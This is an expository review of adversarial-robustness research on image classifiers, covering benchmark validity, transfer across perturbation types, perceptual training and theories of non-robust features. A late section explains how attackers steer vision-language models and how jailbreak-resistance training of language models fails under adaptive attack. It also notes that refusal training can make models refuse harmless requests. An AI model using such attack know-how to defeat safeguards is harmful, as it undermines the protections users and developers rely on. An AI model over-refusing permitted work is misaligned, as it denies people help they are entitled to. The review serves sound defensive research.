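Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly classify 90.46% of the 10,000 attacked test images. Their raters saw only the 2,629 images that fooled the network, and got about 64% of those right on average. The researchers assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. The estimate is probably too high, since people also make mistakes on small, blurry pictures. If people misclassified 5% of those 7,371 images, the estimate would fall to 86.8%.

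The panel is another weakness. Three people are too few to estimate how much human accuracy varies, and these three were members of the team who knew the purpose of the study. They might have been better than outsiders at recognizing objects despite the perturbations, or more willing to judge an image ruined. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, and put some of the images in a public quiz to collect more answers. The images were also designed to fool a network, so the 90.46% does not measure human accuracy against attacks designed to fool people.

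Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers are now divided by 9,273 images instead of 10,000. The estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points, so invalid images account for almost none of it, though they help to explain why neither can reach 100%.

The adjusted score is biased somewhat in the network's favor, because the raters examined only images it had misclassified and so could remove only its failures. Another network would need its own check, because AutoAttack makes different perturbations for each network.

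The study still shows a fault in the benchmark, since some attacked pictures clearly depict the wrong object. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that the attacks used in training also create such images, which would mean that adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong label. They want future attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels. The predicted ceiling and the human estimate are both close to 90%, and the researchers took each figure as support for the other. However, both could easily be off by several points, so the match may be partly luck.

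### The best scores since 2024

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has barely changed since then. RobustBench still ranks the 2024 network first, with 73.71%. *VanillaBench* names a version of that network with an added filtering step as the most robust, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. An adaptive attack lowered this version's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original.

The same add-on has failed in this way twice more. It raised the best 2023 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack then lowered that accuracy to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the add-on's score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, and a 2023 network still leads with 42.66%.

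Wu and colleagues have the strongest result outside the leaderboard. Their larger vision transformer, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and can combine information from any of them, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first. Training the smaller version three times as long raised its accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. On CIFAR-100, the larger version reached 44.07%.

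*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still lists the 2024 network as the best on CIFAR-10. Wang replaced that network's last layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class, and reported that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The test used only a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps, so the 76.4% is not comparable with leaderboard scores. The new layer also masks gradients. Wang designed an attack to deal with this, but nobody can be confident of the gain until others have attacked the design.

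Progress has been faster on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four strong robust classifiers. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, classified 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 59.6% for a robust Swin-L. The higher figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it has a margin of error of about three points.

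Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy with a much larger vision transformer. They trained the model, which has a billion weights, on a collection of more than a billion pictures from the web. It does not appear to be on the leaderboard, since the highest clean accuracy among the 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* is about 81.5%.

The web pictures had captions instead of class labels. A fixed text network turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learned to produce a similar list for the attacked picture. To save computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken pictures with attacks of one or two steps, then finished briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model, and would have taken about 250 times as much without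 these shortcuts.

Smaller experiments show why data and network size have to grow together. Moving from a large to a huge transformer raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points with about 1.3 million training images, but by 2.2 points with about 13 million. When the total number of training examples stayed the same, using more varied images raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by one.

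Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains on ImageNet were levelling off. This is compatible with a ceiling on CIFAR-10, because attacks on ImageNet are allowed only half as large a change to the image, and the additional training images were real and far more varied photographs. Nobody has measured what share of attacked ImageNet test pictures are invalid, so it is unknown how far above 71% a perfect classifier could score.

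## Does the protection carry over to other attacks and other kinds of model?

Nearly every robust accuracy so far comes from an attack limited to the kind of change the network trained on. The min-max objective minimizes the worst loss over the permitted set S, so training doesn't force the network to withstand changes outside S.

The two-feature model has such a failure very close to the permitted set. After one adversarial step, the model had weights (2.115, −0.598) and narrowly withstood every change of up to 0.3 per feature. The worst of these changes moves both features by 0.3 and has an ℓ2 length of 0.42. Lowering the first feature alone by 0.4 is a shorter change, but it takes the margin to 2.115 × 0.1 − 0.598 × 0.4 = −0.03, so the model gets the example wrong.

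### Other norms, warps and colours

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with four kinds of change. These were ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes of length up to 1, smooth warps that move pixels slightly out of place, and recolouring. The last column counts only images that survived all four:

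| Training images | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ examples | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 examples | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warped examples | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Some protection carried over to other attacks. Networks trained on either norm withstood recolouring about as well as the changes they had trained on, and the ℓ2 network kept most of its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. But the ℓ∞ network lost more than half of its robust accuracy under ℓ2 attack and almost all of it under warps.

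The ℓ2 attack works by concentrating its changes on fewer values. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture would move each value by only 4.6/255, which the ℓ∞ network was trained to withstand. If the same perturbation length is concentrated on 100 values, each moves by about 25/255.

To check whether the ℓ2 attack did more damage simply because it was bigger, Laidlaw and colleagues chose budgets that made the different attacks about equally visible to people. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 55.7% under ℓ∞ attack and 3.7% under ℓ2 attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a set of ImageNet attacks that included four new ones, and similarly found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

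### Rotations, patches and fog

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.6% to 2.8% for an ordinary network and from 80.2% to 6.0% for an ℓ∞-trained one, so adversarial training hardly helped against these changes.

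On MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training made the network more vulnerable. The same search cut accuracy to 26.0% for the ordinary network and 1.2% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the harm came from the shifts, which on their own left the ordinary network at 89.8% and the adversarially trained one at 34.1%. With rotations alone, the two scored about the same.

Gradient attacks are poor at finding the rotations and shifts that fool a network, because the loss has many low peaks where the attack can get stuck. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy after 200 gradient steps but only 2.8% under the full search, so a tester who used only a gradient attack would have thought it fairly safe. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, which raised accuracy under the full search to 69.2%. Accuracy rose to about 82% when they also drew the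 training examples from a slightly wider range and had the network vote over several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image.

A patch attack replaces a small part of the picture with anything the attacker chooses. A 5-by-5-pixel patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but each value inside it can change by up to 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so ℓ∞ training offers no guarantee against it. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patches even from their broader threat model. People can see a patch, although it doesn't change what the picture shows.

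Weather needs no attacker at all. CIFAR-10-C is a set of test images with common kinds of damage at five levels of severity, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives these accuracies for it:

| Damage | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Low contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% |
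| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% |

The eight-point gap at the mildest level is about as large as the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes on clean images. At the most severe level the gap grows to 30 points or more, so the training has made the network worse at recognizing foggy images.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation in terms of spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies are fine grain. Fog and low contrast mostly alter the low frequencies, while random noise has much more of its energy in the high ones. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training made networks far less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to the very lowest frequencies. This fits the other results, in which adversarial training improved accuracy under every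 kind of noise tested and many kinds of blur.

### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to expand S to include more kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a model sometimes cannot be robust to all of them at once. They used the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak features centred on 0.03 times the label.

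In that task, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the reliable one. An ℓ1 attacker is limited by the sum of the sizes of all its changes. With a budget of 2, it can reverse the reliable feature, but it can move the total of the weak features, which averages 300, by only 2.

An example of class +1 under the ℓ∞ attack usually has a reliable feature of +1 and weak features centred on −0.03. An example of class −1 under the ℓ1 attack has the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two apart, so a classifier that gains accuracy against one attack loses the same amount against the other. Its average accuracy over the two attacks is at most 50%, which it could also reach by ignoring the input.

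The conflict is less severe on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could pick the more damaging norm for each image. Training on whichever attack gave the higher loss raised the second score to 61.1%. Networks trained against only one attack scored 71.0% on ℓ∞ and 66.2% on ℓ1, so a single network could have reached 66.2% against both if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict. Across these experiments, error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than it would have been without any conflict, and training time grew with the number of attacks.

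A network that withstands each kind of change separately can fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes and on rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On MNIST, the same mixture cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together seemed robust to all three under gradient attacks, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to threshold pixel values, as ℓ∞ training tends to make networks do on this dataset. The gradient is zero at a black pixel below the threshold, so it gives an attack no information about larger changes that would cross the threshold. ℓ∞ changes are too small to cross it, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes can be large enough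 at a few pixels. PGD training is therefore more prone to gradient masking than its good record against ℓ∞ attacks suggests.

### Why a pixel norm is a poor measure of similarity

Pixel norms don't capture what people regard as the same picture, so they can't replace a longer list of permitted changes. A slight rotation looks harmless but produces a large distance, while changing the object in a picture can produce a small one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole picture, is invisible.

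A budget of 19 therefore has no good interpretation. To detect the pineapple, a network must react to some changes of that size, and it may then react to the noise as well. Any set of photographs with small objects raises the same problem, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

Any distance formula available for training a classifier will only approximate human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest known example, so finding one is at least as hard as solving the classification task.

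### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues took their approximation from a neural network. They used a measure called LPIPS, which compares the values inside a network's layers when it processes two pictures. The program rescales those values so that no position or layer dominates, joins them into one long list φ(x), and takes the straight-line distance:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

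Perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max objective but replaces the pixel budget with a limit on perceptual distance, d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The permitted images now form an irregular region that is difficult to project onto, so the training attack instead maximises the loss minus a penalty, which is zero inside the region and grows with the distance outside it. Some training images slightly exceed the limit, which is harmless in training but would make a test invalid. In one version, the network being trained also measures the distance, so the definition of "similar" changes as it learns. The other version measures distance with a fixed AlexNet.

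To test whether the measure agrees with people, the researchers ran an online study with 2,800 pairs of pictures and 14,000 judgements. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and answered whether they were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each type and size of attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even an untrained network matched people's answers better than the ℓ2 norm did. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any single pair of pictures.

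Goodfellow and colleagues questioned this practice in 2015. If nobody can tell two pictures apart but the network's features for them are very different, LPIPS will wrongly place the change between them outside the permitted set, and the network will never train on it. The study's results make this less worrying for the attacks it covered, but it could still happen with others.

On CIFAR-10, with the same four attacks as before, the results were:

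| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ examples | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, network's own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

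The perceptually trained networks were not trained on any of these attacks, yet they did slightly better overall than a network trained on all four, and their training took a quarter of the time. On the ImageNet subset, where a fifth attack used JPEG-based changes, 32.5% of images were still classified correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on a single norm. Perceptual training also gave better accuracy than ordinary adversarial training on images with common damage such as noise and blur.

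The gains came with lower accuracy elsewhere. Accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack fell by about 20 points, and the AlexNet version lost 15 points on clean images compared with ℓ∞ training. A stronger version of the perceptual attack, run within the new threat model, reduced accuracy to 2.1% and 9.8% for the two CIFAR-10 networks, and to 2.4% for the best network on the ImageNet subset. The method therefore did not make networks robust within its own threat model. Its main achievement was to protect against several narrower attacks at once by training on one broad, imperfect distance.

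### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

If training permits changes to an image that are large enough to turn one object into another, it teaches the network to keep its old answer when the answer should change. Tramèr and colleagues call such cases invariance adversarial examples. They looked for them on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes.

For each test digit, the researchers' program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look as much like it as the budget allowed. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, 21 of 100 changes succeeded, and at 0.4, 37 did. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits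 by hand within a budget of 0.4, and 88% of those received a new label.

When digits were altered within a budget of 0.3 so that people read them differently, an ordinary network agreed with the new reading 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. The number of images is small, and the ordinary network was also wrong on most of them. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with different budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

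A proof of robustness gives no protection here. One network was certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate, but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. On the hand-made digits it agreed with them on 12%. The mathematics was correct but rested on the false assumption that changes of 0.4 never alter a digit.

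A network this insensitive can still score well on ordinary tests because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the dataset is so tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

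How far this applies to photographs depends on the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The standard budget of 8/255 is well below both, but it still spoils some pictures, as the check on AutoAttack images in the last section showed. Raising ε until a network withstands everything is therefore not an option.

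### Vision-language and language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question. An attacker who can compute gradients through both parts can choose pixel changes that steer the answer. Image classifiers have the same weakness, but a vision-language model has many more possible wrong outputs.

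One defence is to train only the encoder. Each attack searches for the permitted change δ to an image x that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one, and training adjusts f to reduce that distance. This needs no labels. Engineers can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model because its outputs stay close to the old ones. Wang and colleagues used a related approach when they trained a billion-weight network to match images with captions while under attack.

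The protection is still limited to pixel changes up to a set size. Training an encoder this way doesn't teach it to ignore a legible sentence in the image, since the encoder is meant to read such text. Nor does the training protect against attacks in the text of the question.

Text has no natural equivalent of ε. Nobody can change a word by 3%, and a single "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can leave it the same. Adversarial training of a language model usually aims at a certain behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request however the user phrases it, and developers have two main ways of generating the attacks:

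- They can search for actual text that makes the model misbehave, and train it to respond properly to that text. The examples are realistic, but each search may take many runs of the model, and the next attacker may write something quite different.
- They can perturb the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. These are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels, and training is far cheaper. But some of those perturbations correspond to no text that anyone could type, and some texts move the activations further than the budget allows.

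The cost in clean accuracy also has a counterpart, because a model trained hard to refuse may start refusing harmless requests.

These defences have done as badly under adaptive evaluation as those for images. Some of the defences that *The Attacker Moves Second* broke had trained the model on examples of attacks, and the agent-made attacks in *Claudini* make training on a fixed collection of known attacks less useful. Training can make known attacks fail and raise the effort an attacker needs, but it has not yet produced a language model that can be relied on to resist new attacks.

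Official guidance is also cautious. When NIST finished the previous edition of its guide to attacks and defences in March 2025, Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported that the guide offered specific solutions for different attacks but warned that current mitigation was still developing. NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index of them, but does not assess adversarial training separately. An agent reads web pages, files and messages written by strangers, and developers have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit for this material.

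## Why are networks fooled by changes that people do not notice?

Adversarial training mostly protects a network against the kinds of change it trained on. Whether another method could do better depends partly on why networks are vulnerable, and researchers still disagree about that. Some blame the way a network adds up its inputs, while others blame the patterns it learns from its training data. A 2026 proposal focuses on the enormous range of images that a network assigns to each class.

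### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit with n = 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. That is enough to reverse a fairly confident answer. In logistic regression, a score of −2 gives the label +1 a probability of 12%, and a score of 1.92 gives it 87%. Each pixel contributed only 0.005 to the shift.

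The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 0.1 regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect on the total grows with that number. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", a message hidden in a picture by chance. The unit responds to whatever matches its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. The formula assumes that weights stay the same size as images get larger. If they shrink in proportion to 1/n, the shift does not grow.

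The best evidence for this explanation is that even a linear model is easy to fool. A logistic regression model trained to tell threes from sevens misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25. So a model can be vulnerable without the depth or complicated decision boundary that some researchers had suspected was the cause. Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. FGSM, an attack that treats the loss as linear, fooled deep networks too.

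If linearity is the cause, adversarial training has to make a network less linear. The output must stay almost constant around each training image but change quickly between classes, which a linear model cannot do. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did something like this when it learned to set pixel values below a threshold to zero. The explanation also fits their finding that robust networks need to be larger.

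The linearity explanation does not fit the failure of FGSM training against PGD. If the loss were nearly linear within the perturbation budget, training on FGSM examples would have been enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also reports that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Nor does linearity explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

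### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks learn these patterns because they are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful, but a small perturbation can reverse it. The 10,000 weak features in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues are examples. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

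To test this on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values for both images. They then labeled the changed image with x's label. Because the second image was picked at random, only features that the adversarially trained network used should have predicted this label. For comparison, they made another set of training images in the same way with an ordinary network.

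They then trained new networks on these images, with no attacks during training, and tested them on normal test images:

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
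| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Filtering the training images, with no other change, made an ordinarily trained network partly robust, so the images contribute to the vulnerability. But at the larger perturbation budget, this network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and built training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the correct label. They chose a target label for each training image, altered the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network predicted the target, and gave the altered image the target label. In one set they chose the targets at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so the whole set would look mislabelled to a person, with every cat labelled "deer" and every deer labelled "dog".

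New networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on normal test images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted labels are the stricter test because everything a person sees in those images points to a wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible content would call a normal cat a deer, but the trained network gave such shifted labels to only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, the network trained on those images gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The perturbations made for the ordinary network must therefore have contained information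 about the target class that also holds for unaltered photographs.

This would explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by adversarial images made for the original network.

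On this account, adversarial training works by making a network stop using features that an attacker can reverse. Accuracy on unaltered images falls because those features were useful, and the network needs more images because each one now contains less information it can use. Both effects match the experiments described earlier, but they could have other explanations.

### Bugs as well as features

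The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code. The dispute was mainly about how to interpret the results.

A perturbation towards "cat" might add faint traces of features that people see in cats. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random targets but 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted ones. Visible cues could therefore explain part of the accuracy with random targets, but Goh found no sign that they helped with shifted targets.

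*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it still got wrong, and used its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered images with these labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace attributed all these results to distillation, because even a trained network's wrong answers reveal how it classifies images.

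Adversarial examples can also exist without any useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fool one network but that ten similar networks still classify correctly. These perturbations produced the target label 98.6% of the time in the attacked network but only 0.8% of the time in a newly trained one, where ordinary PGD perturbations did so 52.1% of the time. Training on the shifted set also failed, giving 2.5% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network.

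Nakkiran also built a task without non-robust features. Classifiers had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after training on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand very large changes to the images. But a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

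Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had meant that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing bugs will not be enough. They had created the shifted set partly to rule out the leakage that Goh described. They accepted that distillation occurred, but argued that accuracy can transfer from one network to another only through features that work on normal images. The labels on Nakkiran's special images matched the attacked network's answers just as well, yet almost no accuracy transferred through them.

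This is a good answer to Wallace. The team's further claim, that networks trained on the shifted set learn the hidden pattern more than the visible one, is less secure. In their own experiment, the networks gave 43.7% of test images the correct label, which follows from the hidden pattern, and 16.2% the shifted label, which follows from the visible one. But in Nakkiran's replication, which used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Networks can clearly learn from patterns that people don't see, but how much they favour them over visible ones depends on the details of the attack and the training.

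Later replications supported the relabelling experiment but found weaker results for the one with filtered images, so filtering the data is no substitute for adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and measured 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Their network trained on filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found weak results for filtered images, with 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

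Li and colleagues also questioned how useful the hidden patterns are. They trained networks on the filtered images without labels, for example to fill in missing patches or remove noise, and then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, images filtered through a robust network gave at least 79% of the accuracy of the original images with every training method, while images filtered through an ordinary network gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their results suggest that a pattern's usefulness depends on the training method as well as the data. This does not overturn the relabelling result, because a pattern can predict labels on new photographs without helping a network fill in a missing patch.

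Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks exploit bugs and how often they exploit features. They trained four more copies of each attacked network and checked whether a perturbation also changed the average output of the copies. If that output moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the perturbation was probably a bug. By this measure, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network at 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the standard budget. Attacks at the standard budget therefore almost always changed something that the copies also responded to. What they responded to need not be a real pattern in the data, because networks of the same design could share a flaw.

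For an adversarially trained network, the share of bugs at 8/255 was 37%, but far fewer attacks succeeded than against the ordinary network. The smallest change that altered the shared features averaged about 13/255, compared with about 3/255 for the ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training both makes features more robust and protects against bugs. The protection against bugs would not follow if the training only removed non-robust features.

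The hidden patterns may also be less foreign to human vision than the relabelled images suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, filtering could not cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones. This would help to explain why Crawford and colleagues' network went back to using non-robust features after being trained on filtered images.

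### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond photographs to every possible image that a network accepts as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all images x with

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to that class. To collect samples, their program starts from an image of random noise and follows the gradient until the probability exceeds 90%. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise to a person, even though the network is confident that it shows a cat.

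They measured the dimension of each set mainly with the participation ratio. This uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along independent directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. The maximum for CIFAR-10 images is 3,072, the number of values in each image.

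The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for photographs of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The gap also appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its sets for meaningful captions.

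Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the set of "cat" images extends in almost every direction, which puts almost any picture close to it, including every picture of a dog. They illustrated this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. Leaving aside a term for the ellipsoid's size, the average squared distance from a random image to the set is about (3,072 − d)/6. In their simulation, this distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. A normal attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, so the model supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

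They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its sets tended to have, and the further the sets were from random images. In the most robust networks, a few samples looked like horses, dogs or deer. These samples came from the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions, between 80 and 140 in one network. If the explanation is right, adversarial training works by shrinking these sets, and networks cannot become as robust as people until the sets have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

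The evidence for this is a correlation. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the comparison cannot show whether reducing it would make a network robust. Adversarial training could separately lower the dimension and increase robustness. The relationship is also loose at moderate levels of robustness. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with one-step attacks has a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratios range from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

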